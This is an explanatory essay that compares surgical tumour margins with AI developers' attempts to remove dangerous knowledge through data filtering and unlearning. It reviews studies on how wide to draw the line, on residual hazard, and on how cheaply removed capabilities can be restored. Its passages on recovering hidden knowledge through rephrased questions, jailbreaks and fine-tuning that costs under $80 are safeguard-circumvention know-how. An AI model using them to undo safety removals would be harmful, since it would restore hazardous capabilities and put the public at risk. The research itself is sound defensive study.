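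There are several reasons to treat this result cautiously. The two groups' tumours overlap little in size. Three-quarters of class 1 tumours were 14 mL or smaller, while three-quarters of class 2 tumours were 8 mL or larger, so the model had few similar patients to compare and relied on estimates for the rest. The reported P value, below 0.0001, is also surprisingly small for a group of 35. The analysis clustered patients by hospital, which can understate uncertainty when there are only two clusters. The surgeons also had the same aim in both classes, so the ratio of 0.62 did not come from a deliberate decision to cut wider. Removing the extra tissue may still have helped, but the ratio may also reflect some feature of small, accessible tumours that the model did not account for.

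The result also lost statistical significance in some subgroups. Among patients who started the standard course, the hazard ratio was 0.63 with a P value of 0.20. Johnstad and colleagues take this as a sign that differences in treatment may have influenced the main result. But the estimate barely changed, and a group of 18 is too small to confirm or exclude an effect of that size. Patients aged 70 or over also showed no significant advantage, and data on class 1 were again sparse in that group.

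At the other end of the scale, confounding also makes it hard to tell whether removing part of the tumour prolongs survival. Patients in class 3 lived a median of 11 months and those who had only a biopsy lived 6. But 43% of the biopsy group had more than one tumour site, compared with 14% of class 3, and 13% started the standard course, compared with 50%. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for class 3 compared with biopsy was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.10.

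Johnstad and colleagues cite two other findings that support the same conclusion and depend less on surgeons' choice of patients. A French randomised trial in people aged 70 or over found no difference in survival between resection and biopsy. In a Dutch registry, hospitals that performed biopsies more often did not have worse survival. The case for removing all or nearly all of the enhancing tumour is stronger because a reanalysis of trial data also supports it. Johnstad and colleagues suggest the evidence could favour an "all-or-nothing" strategy, in which surgeons either remove all of the enhancing tumour or take only a biopsy.

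### The 2025 reconstruction

In *Prognostic revalidation of RANO categories for extent of resection in glioblastoma*, Wach, Vychopen and Güresir (2025) report a much larger apparent benefit from wider resection. They didn't have the original patient records, so they traced the survival curves printed in three earlier studies and used software to estimate survival times for 580 individual patients. Median survival was 35.6 months for the 163 patients in class 1 and 13.9 months for everyone else, with a hazard ratio of 0.28 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37). They conclude that supramaximal resection provides a significant survival benefit.

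This method can recover when patients died but not their age, fitness or tumour type, so the hazard ratio is not adjusted for those differences. The lack of adjustment would be a problem in any comparison of this kind, and the way patients were selected made it much worse here.

Most of the class 1 patients appear to have come from *Incorporating supramaximal resection into survival stratification of IDH-wildtype glioblastoma* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a scale to predict survival from four factors: age, fitness, extent of resection and methylation of the MGMT gene, a chemical change that makes a tumour more sensitive to temozolomide. Among the patients used to build the scale, median survival was 57.3 months in the best group, who were younger and had both methylation and supramaximal resection. It was 14.3 months in the worst group, who had poor fitness, no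 methylation and incomplete resection.

Wach and colleagues used the best group to represent supramaximal resection and the worst group to represent lesser surgery. They left out the two groups in between because some of those patients might also have had supramaximal resections. The reconstruction therefore compares many patients who had every known advantage with many who had none, and counts the difference as an effect of surgery. They list as a limitation that the patients from the best group all had methylated tumours and were 65 or younger. A surgeon can't use the ratio of 0.28 to work out how much a wider cut would help a particular patient.

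Broader reviews report smaller or less consistent effects. Chaulagain, Smolanka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy Assessment of Supramarginal Resection Versus Gross Total Resection in Glioblastoma*, pooled observational studies and found a hazard ratio of 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 0.97. They caution that this association may not be causal. Harper and colleagues list many studies that favour wider resection, but also a study of 565 patients in which median survival was 15.0 months after wider resection and 17.1 months after standard removal of the enhancing tumour.

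Supramaximal resection may also benefit only some patients. In *Associations of supramaximal resection with outcome in glioblastoma across age groups*, a later RANO group study of 1,260 patients, it was associated with longer survival only in people under 65, who lived 40 months with it and 20 without. Younger patients may have more to gain from surgery, but this study was also retrospective, so the selection of easier tumours for supramaximal resection could have inflated the difference.

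If surgeons make the deepest cuts in the easiest cases, cutting deeper will look more effective than it is. AI researchers risk a similar mistake if they test capability removal on knowledge that is easy to separate from the rest of what a model knows, then expect equally deep removal to work as well on dangerous knowledge that is harder to separate.

### Trials that assign the cut at random

Random assignment addresses this problem by spreading easy and difficult tumours across both groups. It is harder to arrange for brain tumours than for skin tumours, because surgeons can't ethically assign a wide cut to a patient whose tumour borders the speech area. Trials must therefore admit only patients who could safely have either operation.

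*A phase II pilot randomized controlled trial to assess the feasibility* (Mansouri, Lai and colleagues, 2022) describes a small trial to test whether such a comparison was feasible. A larger trial, BOLD, is under way in northern Europe and Austria. According to Onderzoek met Mensen, the Dutch register of medical research, two neurosurgeons must agree beforehand that a wider resection is possible, and patients whose enhancing tumour involves several lobes can't take part. Surgeons then remove either the enhancing tumour alone or the tumour and tissue clearly beyond it. Tundra Space's *Supramarginal Resection in Glioblastoma*, a copy of the trial's international register entry, specifies an intended margin of at least 10 mm. It lists 90 patients and says recruitment has closed, with completion expected in December 2030. *The SUPRAMAX Study* also compares the two approaches prospectively, but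 its register entry classes it as observational.

ATLAS/NOA-29, the trial that Schneider and colleagues describe, avoids having to define a margin by borrowing an operation from epilepsy surgery. Its surgeons will treat 178 people with glioblastoma near the front of the temporal lobe. They will remove the enhancing tumour in half of them and the whole front part of the lobe in the other half, up to 6.5 cm from its tip, or 4 cm on the side that usually handles language. The trial team assigns the operation during surgery, after a rapid laboratory test has indicated a high-grade glioma. The larger operation will count as superior only if it lengthens survival without worsening quality of life.

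Schneider and colleagues chose the number of patients for their trial by assuming that median survival would rise from 17 to 27.5 months, a gain close to the ten-month advantage in the first RANO figures. If the true benefit is nearer to the five months under the final definition, or the one month in the Nordic cohort, the trial could easily miss it. BOLD, with about half as many patients, is even less likely to detect it.

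## How widely to draw the line around a dangerous capability

Dangerous knowledge is more like a glioblastoma than a melanoma, because it has no visible edge. A developer still has to draw a line by choosing which topics a filter drops or which texts go into a forget set. In a few recent experiments, researchers have moved that line and measured how much dangerous knowledge the model lost and how much its other abilities suffered.

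### Width, strength and precision

Margin width is the amount of harmless material that a developer removes along with the hazardous target. A filter that drops only papers on making viruses more transmissible has almost no margin. One that drops all virology has a wide margin, and one that drops all biology and medicine has a wider one.

Strength is how hard a method pushes the model away from what lies inside the line. In unlearning, it depends on settings such as the number of training steps and the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate while keeping the line fixed. At higher rates, models forgot more of the target but also lost more of what they should have kept. Ordinary filtering offers little control over strength, since a document is either in the training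 data or not. Developers can gain some control by training the model against chosen text during pretraining, although *DETER* (2026) notes that the most useful text for this isn't necessarily the text they filter out.

A classifier's precision is the share of the text it flags that belongs inside the line, and its recall is the share of the text inside the line that it flags. The hazardous-biology classifier that Shilov and colleagues cite, from the Deep Ignorance project, had high recall but low precision. More than half of the text it flagged was harmless, and nobody had chosen that text as a margin. A deliberate margin surrounds the target, where stray hazardous material is most likely to be, but a classifier's errors can fall anywhere.

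A model may lose harmless virology knowledge because the line was drawn too widely, the removal method was applied too strongly or the classifier was too imprecise, and each problem needs a different remedy. These causes can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, if a developer lowers the score at which a classifier flags a document, the margin widens and precision usually also falls.

### Removing biology from a small model

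Shilov and colleagues compared a narrow filter with a wide one. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens, and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They labeled articles using Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The narrow filter dropped only biology articles, while the wide one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The filtered models ran for as many training steps as an unfiltered one, so they trained on more of the remaining text.

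The team trained another model on every article using Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which they had also used to remove Spanish. As in that experiment, text on the target subject could change only a small set of reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. This time they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer, and switched these off during training on a random tenth of the other articles.

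The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text. They counted how many biology tokens each model needed to predict biology articles as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with an unfiltered model that had undergone RMU.

The compute penalty measures damage. A penalty of 67% means an ordinary model would reach the same performance with 67% less training.

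| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore biology | Effect on medicine, chemistry and earth science | Effect on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 85 million | 7% penalty | 10% gain |
| Wide filter | 92 million | 67% penalty | 15% gain |
| SGTM | 92 million | 38% penalty | 5–6% penalty |
| RMU | 13 million | Not reported | Not reported |

The wide filter added very little benefit. An attacker would need 8% more biology text to restore the knowledge, while the penalty on neighbouring subjects rose from 7% to 67%. Widening the filter hardly changed how much biology the model learned in the first place, since the penalty on biology itself was about 95% with both filters. Whether the developer removed biology during pretraining or afterwards mattered much more than the filter's width, as the low figure for RMU shows. This resembles breast surgery, where clearing the edge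 of the tumour brings most of the benefit.

Two widths are too few to show where the benefit levels off. The test of neighbouring knowledge covered exactly the subjects that the wide filter had dropped, so the 67% penalty applies only to the margin itself. The experiment had no separate test of subjects just beyond the margin, such as physics. The team repeated the comparison with military history and warfare as the target and found a similar trade-off. But all these models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone do something dangerous.

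Reversing SGTM took as much biology text as reversing the wide filter, and SGTM lost less in neighbouring subjects, but it learned everything else more slowly. The table measures this penalty against an unfiltered model. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on other subjects because they used the training time saved on biology to learn them. SGTM was therefore further behind the filtered models, by 15 to 20% of the original training budget.

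Some of SGTM's apparent durability may come from this general weakness, because a weaker model takes longer to learn anything. To check, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier versions of the filtered models that were no better than SGTM at general knowledge. SGTM's small advantage over the narrow filter disappeared, and the two took about as long to recover. SGTM still performed far better than RMU.

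### A margin that nobody chose

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to much larger, already pretrained mixture-of-experts models. These models divide part of each layer into many small networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. The researchers added new experts and trained the model so that hazardous text changed only those. They then deleted the new experts and used a light round of RMU to clean up what remained.

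In Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 32.4% on the hazardous biology test and from 82.4% to 77.2% on a broad exam of general knowledge. Across the three models tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the general exam's questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the loss. Jin and colleagues had not set out to remove those subjects. They learned how wide their margin was only afterwards, as breast surgeons do, whereas Shilov and colleagues planned the width of their filters in advance, as melanoma surgeons do.

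The removal method may have little effect on this kind of margin. In one of the models, Gemma 4, ordinary RMU removed about as much hazardous biology as the new method, and scores on the ten neighbouring subjects were almost the same afterwards (60.4% with RMU and 59.8% with the new method). This is a single comparison, but it suggests that much of the damage comes from how closely the subjects overlap, or from the choice of forget set, which was the same for both methods.

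### When the labels miss part of the target

SGTM is a form of gradient routing, a way of controlling which parts of a network each piece of text can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach and found that routing text with a narrow label can also affect where a model learns about a much broader subject. In one experiment, the researchers confined learning about the word "California" to one of the numbers that a model passes between its layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied the rule only to "California". They call this effect absorption.

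Absorption explains why SGTM tolerates labelling errors. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of a model trained in the ordinary way on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Under filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

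*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports the same advantage with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models with 800 million parameters. The researchers scored each model on the subjects it was meant to lack, with 1 matching a model trained on everything. When half the training data had no labels, the score was 0.60 with removable modules and 0.85 with filtering. With complete labels, the modules gave results close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

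But absorption also means that the developer doesn't fully control the width of the margin. Deleting the part of the network that holds "California" would probably damage some knowledge of Oregon too. This may help explain why SGTM had a 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science even though the model had read all those articles. The narrow filter, which also kept those articles, had a penalty of only 7%. Slower training accounts for some of the difference, but part of the medical knowledge probably ended up in the reserved weights and was deleted with them. *Modular Pretraining* acknowledges that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

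### Filtering words instead of documents

A web page about hydroponic farming may include a sentence on food poisoning. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the farming material with it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that removes only the tokens related to the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

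Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. They then either let the model read the flagged tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. Using the placeholder removed more medical knowledge.

Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter at different widths by varying the classifier's threshold so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the models with token filtering kept more knowledge of biology, so the more precise filter didn't leave more of the hazard behind. Ultrasound guidance did much the same in breast surgery, removing the tumor as thoroughly while taking less of the tissue around it.

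The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the model matched an ordinary one trained with about a 30th of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than an ordinary model on biology, and about the same on other subjects.

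The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine later. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, token filtering took about 13 times as many tokens to reverse as RMU, and document filtering took about 1.5 times as many. Token filtering therefore beat document filtering by a factor of about nine on this measure, compared with more than 200 on the slowdown measure.

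This approach depends heavily on the quality of the labels. When the researchers flipped some of them at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier by catching more of the medical text it would otherwise miss. It also removes more harmless text, but a large enough model can learn much of the same material from what remains. A wide margin therefore partly compensates for uncertainty about where the line falls, and a better classifier reduces the need for one.

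Medicine is also a broad and fairly recognisable subject. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument because their classifier identifies text about medicine rather than the text that contributes most to medical ability. A developer who wanted to remove one dangerous laboratory skill might not be able to target it that narrowly.

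### Forgetting too little and too much at once

Unlearning can remove too little knowledge or too much. Peleg and colleagues call it under-forgetting when the target knowledge resurfaces in response to a different question, and over-forgetting when knowledge outside the target disappears. They built a test called SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events) to measure both. One of its four topics is the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

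For each topic, the researchers wrote questions about 25 facts. For example, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the number of seconds and asks which shuttle it was, and an indirect question refers only to "the disaster of January 1986". The researchers also reworded each question in several ways, and counted a fact as forgotten only if no version revealed it.

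They graded the knowledge to keep in 16 tiers by how close it is to the target. The closest tier includes Challenger's earlier flights, and more distant tiers cover other shuttles, other accidents and other space missions. Some questions share only a word or a sentence pattern with the target, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor. The tiers give a rough scale of distance, which most tests of unlearning lack, although another language model proposed them and people corrected them.

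Peleg and colleagues first used several methods to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama on a simpler dataset, which had only direct questions about the disaster and none from the closest tier.

| Method | Facts revealed by direct questions | Facts revealed by any question | Correct answers in the closest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 0% |
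| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% |

RMU looks successful if the model is tested only with direct questions, but each fact still came out under some form of questioning, and the model could no longer answer anything about Challenger's other flights. A surgeon who cuts off-centre can similarly leave tumour on one side and remove too much healthy tissue on the other. Cutting wider would remove even more healthy tissue and might still leave tumour behind.

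The line RMU drew seemed to follow the word "Challenger" more than a subject. The damage appeared whenever the word was capitalized, whatever the question was about, and never when it was lowercase. Other methods had similar trouble. When the researchers asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", most of the unlearned models gave a wrong or meaningless answer.

Better training data solved much of this. Peleg and colleagues reran the methods with added reverse questions about the disaster and examples of nearby knowledge to keep. With gradient ascent, the share of facts that the model still revealed fell from 16% to 4%. Its average score on everything it was meant to keep rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model. With RMU, the model still revealed every fact, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that RMU worked better with retain text unlike the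 target. For the other methods, specifying what lay just outside the line made the removal more complete and less damaging.

JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse questions about the target, performed best. Peleg and colleagues designed both this method and the test, and they tuned all the methods on the Challenger topic, so an independent comparison would be useful. Even with the better data, using JensUn++ to remove all four topics one after another from three models lowered accuracy in the closest tier by between 3 and 9 percentage points. SUITE tests facts about events and people, which may be easier to separate from related knowledge than a practical skill is.

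### Keeping only what is listed

A developer could draw the line around the knowledge to keep instead of around the hazard. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tried this with models intended for medicine or mathematics. They gave the model examples of what it should retain and removed as much of everything else as possible. This is the widest possible margin, because it targets all the harmless knowledge outside the chosen field along with the hazard.

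They had no forget set. The model generated text of its own, and the training made it less certain about that text while also training it normally on the retain set. The quantity to minimise was

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] \;-\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text $x$. The first term is lowest when the model considers every possible next token equally likely. The second is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the model's predictions on a question came close to this state of complete uncertainty, a separate rule replaced its answer with a fixed refusal.

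Exclusive Unlearning gave much broader protection than conventional unlearning. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, conventional unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples stopped the model from answering plain harmful questions. But when the researchers disguised such questions with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), about 42% of the attempts succeeded. With Exclusive Unlearning, fewer than 1% did. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice tests fell slightly, from 51% to 48%.

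Outside medicine, the same model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, and its score on a broad exam fell from 44% to 23%, about what guessing would achieve. Sasaki and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for specialised models. Such a wide margin would be unacceptable for a general assistant.

The method also works less well on topics close to the subject being retained. After unlearning, the model could still answer some general questions, many of them about health or biology. The harmful test questions lay far from medicine in the model's internal representations, which is probably why the method removed them so reliably. Questions about dangerous pathogens could lie much closer. If so, a medical model might keep the hazardous biology that a developer most wants to remove, even after losing nearly all its mathematics.

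Even this margin did not make the removal permanent. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 400 examples of general instructions, the success rate of attacks rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppressed the harmful abilities but did not fully erase them from the weights.

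## How much hazard remains after removal

A model can score low on a dangerous capability right after removal and still retain some of it. Similarly, in the B-06 trial, cancer often returned after lumpectomy alone even though the margins had looked clean. Surgeons had to wait years to find out whether they had left any cancer behind, but a developer can check for remaining capability much sooner by trying to restore it.

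### Three levels of residual hazard

Displayed hazard is what a model reveals when someone asks directly, and most benchmarks measure only this. Elicitable hazard is what a determined person can draw out by asking in other ways, without changing the weights. Relearnable hazard is what returns after further training.

Which kind of hazard matters most depends on how much access people have to the model. People who use a model through an interface such as a chat website can only send it text, so its developer needs to worry mainly about displayed and elicitable hazard. The developer can also watch for suspicious requests and withdraw the model. Relearnable hazard becomes important if customers can fine-tune the model or if someone steals the weights.

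If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and nobody can recall the copies. Relearnable hazard then matters most, and good results on the other two levels offer little reassurance. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, argues in its post *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when users have to go through an interface the developer monitors.

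Even the hazard a model displays is easy to misjudge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the models had scored close to chance on the ordinary multiple-choice test after unlearning.

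### Facts that came back under questioning

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used harmless facts to measure the gap between displayed and elicitable hazard. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then used several unlearning methods to remove what the model had learned from the 40 questions about two of these authors.

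A standard measure called Forget Quality compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the removed authors, and a score near 1 means the two behave alike. The researchers also asked each model the 40 questions in eight forms designed to draw out the facts. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

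Three of the methods, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, train the model to treat the unwanted answers as bad ones. The fourth was RMU.

| Method | Forget Quality | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | Not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect Forget Quality score, yet it lowered the leak rate by only 13 percentage points. RMU had the highest leak rate, 84.3%, and also the lowest Forget Quality, so in that case the standard measure was some warning of the leakage.

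These rates probably overstate how much the models retained. A person who checked ten of the responses without seeing the scores agreed with the automated judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. In the third, it scored a real leak at 0.190 and so missed it.

Some correct answers may also have been guesses. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model correctly stated that an invented author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never encountered him might well guess that from his name. Gupta and colleagues mainly compare their leak rates with those of the model before unlearning. Putting the same questions to a model that had never learned about the two authors would show how many leaks were guesses.

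The amount of hazard a tester finds also depends on how hard they try. When Gupta and colleagues only translated the questions into seven other languages, about 3% of the responses leaked. A tester who had stopped there would have thought the unlearning had worked. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because Gupta and colleagues judged the responses to the translated questions by overlap in wording.

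### Relearning cost

Relearning cost is the least further training needed to bring a model's performance on the target back to that of an unfiltered model. If $\theta$ stands for the weights after removal, $\theta_0$ for the weights of the unfiltered model and $S$ for the score on the target, then

$$C(\theta) = \min_{r \in R}\,\{\, c(r) : S(\theta_r) \ge S(\theta_0) \,\}.$$

Here $r$ is a training run, $\theta_r$ are the weights it produces, and $c(r)$ is the number of steps, tokens or dollars it uses. $R$ is the set of all runs anyone could try.

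No tester can try every way of retraining a model to recover a removed capability. The result of each run depends on the text the tester has collected, the learning rate and when the tester stops. A learning rate that is too low wastes steps, while one that is too high can damage the model before it recovers the capability. If the cheapest successful run costs $80, the true relearning cost is at most $80, and someone with better data or settings might spend much less. A failed run shows only that those choices didn't work, so it doesn't set a lower limit on the cost.

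It can be hard to predict which data will reverse unlearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that a small set of text only loosely related to the target could do it. A tester who tried only text on the target itself might therefore overestimate how hard the unlearning is to reverse.

Many researchers fix the amount of further training in advance and measure how much of the removed ability returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a test that gave every unlearned model the same further training. The ability returned most in models unlearned with the methods that had looked best beforehand. In Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, the further training raised accuracy by 28 percentage points from close to chance.

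A small recovery in such a test doesn't always mean that the removal was durable. Models that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had little to recover. Nor does a recovery always mean that the target knowledge has returned. In one case, the further training instead partly repaired a model that unlearning had broken. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know how well the model performed on the target and on other subjects before and after the removal.

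### Keeping the material out from the start

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowledge is harder to restore if the model never learned it. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had filtered out hazardous biology.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was drawn from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents weren't flagged and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then read the flagged documents and cleared those that seemed harmless. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

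The researchers compared a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong filter dropped every document that the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. The weak filter treated the main text the same way but used the classifier on the final collection, dropping only 5.0% of it.

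Both versions removed a lot of harmless text because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Shilov and colleagues cite 98% recall and 44% precision for the project's filtering, which is consistent with that choice.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense and reading, or on a broad exam with its biology subjects removed. But they left virology and medical genetics out of both their general score and their separate biology score, because those subjects overlap with the target. So their results don't show how filtering affected the knowledge closest to the target, where Li and colleagues' unlearning had done the most damage.

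The test of hazardous knowledge also needed correcting, because a model with no relevant knowledge could score 46% on the original multiple-choice questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that hid the options, on which the filtered models performed no better than chance.

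They then trained the models further on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. They reported that filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful text, as RMU does. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. A customer adapting a model for harmless work could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

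Other methods that act during pretraining also hold up well. Anthropic found that GRAM, like SGTM, resisted relearning about as well as filtering did.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous knowledge that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary, while models with circuit breaking still tended to answer poorly. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together.

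This risk doesn't fit neatly into the three levels because the knowledge was never in the weights. It may also be less dangerous than it seems, since someone who already has the text can read it without a model. For a model behind an interface, the ability to use supplied text could even be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

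### Removing viruses from protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about filtering. Several of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. Biologists use these models to study and design proteins, and developers usually publish the weights.

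The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Their narrowest filter dropped only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries. The widest dropped all viral proteins and others closely related to them, which made up 4.8%.

Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size, because larger models improved more when they were trained on unfiltered data. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the improvement from the smallest filtered model to the largest was only about 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement for viral proteins (confidence interval 13 to 60%), but 99% for other proteins.

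In the 650-million-parameter models, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but caused only 1.6 times the loss on viral proteins. As with Shilov and colleagues' biology filters, the narrow filter achieved most of the effect. But here, widening the margin barely reduced performance on other proteins, which suggests that the models had learned little about them from viral ones. Few subjects in ordinary text are likely to be so independent of the rest.

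The average loss hides large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences. In the mutation tests, performance on some other families fell by almost nothing. A developer who looked only at the average could conclude that the filter had removed an ability that mostly remained for many viruses.

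Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. At $4 an hour for a high-end chip, that costs between $47 and $79. The range is wide because the team scored this model at only four points during the further training. This was the most expensive recovery they measured. Models with 650 million parameters needed less than 5 exaFLOPs, and the two smallest models had already recovered when they were first scored.

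The recovered models became slightly worse on other proteins, but an attacker would probably accept this loss, which was less than a tenth of the gap the training had closed.

Some hazardous knowledge may survive filtering even without further training. BioRiskEval reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models. Scale AI, which provides data and testing for AI developers, worked on the test with several universities.

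### Durable compared with what?

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. Much of the disagreement comes from the standard each team used. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards added after pretraining, which a few hundred steps of further training can often undo. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether an attacker could afford to undo filtering.

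The amounts of computing were similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longest training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that run used about 13 exaFLOPs, close to the 14 to 24 needed for the largest protein model. O'Brien and colleagues emphasise how well their models had resisted up to the end of the run, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that point as the most training that recovery would need. Either way, an attacker with a suitable dataset would not find the computing expensive.

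Neither price includes finding and preparing the data, and a suitable dataset may be much harder to obtain for a language model than for a protein model. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, but an attacker would have to search for good text on a dangerous technique, and some practical knowledge may never have been written down. The protein models learned little about a missing virus family from the others, so they needed that family's data. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to such data as well as to the models.

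The two teams also measured different abilities. The protein models only had to relearn to predict sequences and the effects of mutations, and further training on sequences directly practises sequence prediction. *Deep Ignorance* used questions about biology, which are further from the training task. Neither test shows whether the model could help someone cause harm.

It isn't clear whether filtering becomes more durable in larger models. In the protein models, the amount of training needed to recover the capability grew with model size, both in total and as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford had found that this share shrank with size in language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may have affected their trend. They suggest that if it continues, the training required could become a real obstacle to recovery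 in much larger models.

### What deletion could mean

Even perfect deletion would leave a model that could learn the subject again. This helps explain the seemingly low recovery cost of $80 for a model that never saw the removed material.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use one word for two different goals. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. They define each goal by the retrained model that it tries to match:

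$$\text{untraining: } A(D \setminus S), \qquad \text{unlearning: } A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}).$$

$A$ is the training procedure, $D$ is the training data and $S$ is the forget set. $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every example in the data that shows the unwanted behaviour, including those the developer hasn't found.

Suppose a developer lists 1,000 documents about a dangerous technique, but the training data contains another 50,000. A model retrained without the 1,000 would probably know the technique just as well. Untraining would therefore barely change the model, while unlearning would have to change it a lot. Untraining suits a person who wants their own records removed, but a developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability needs unlearning.

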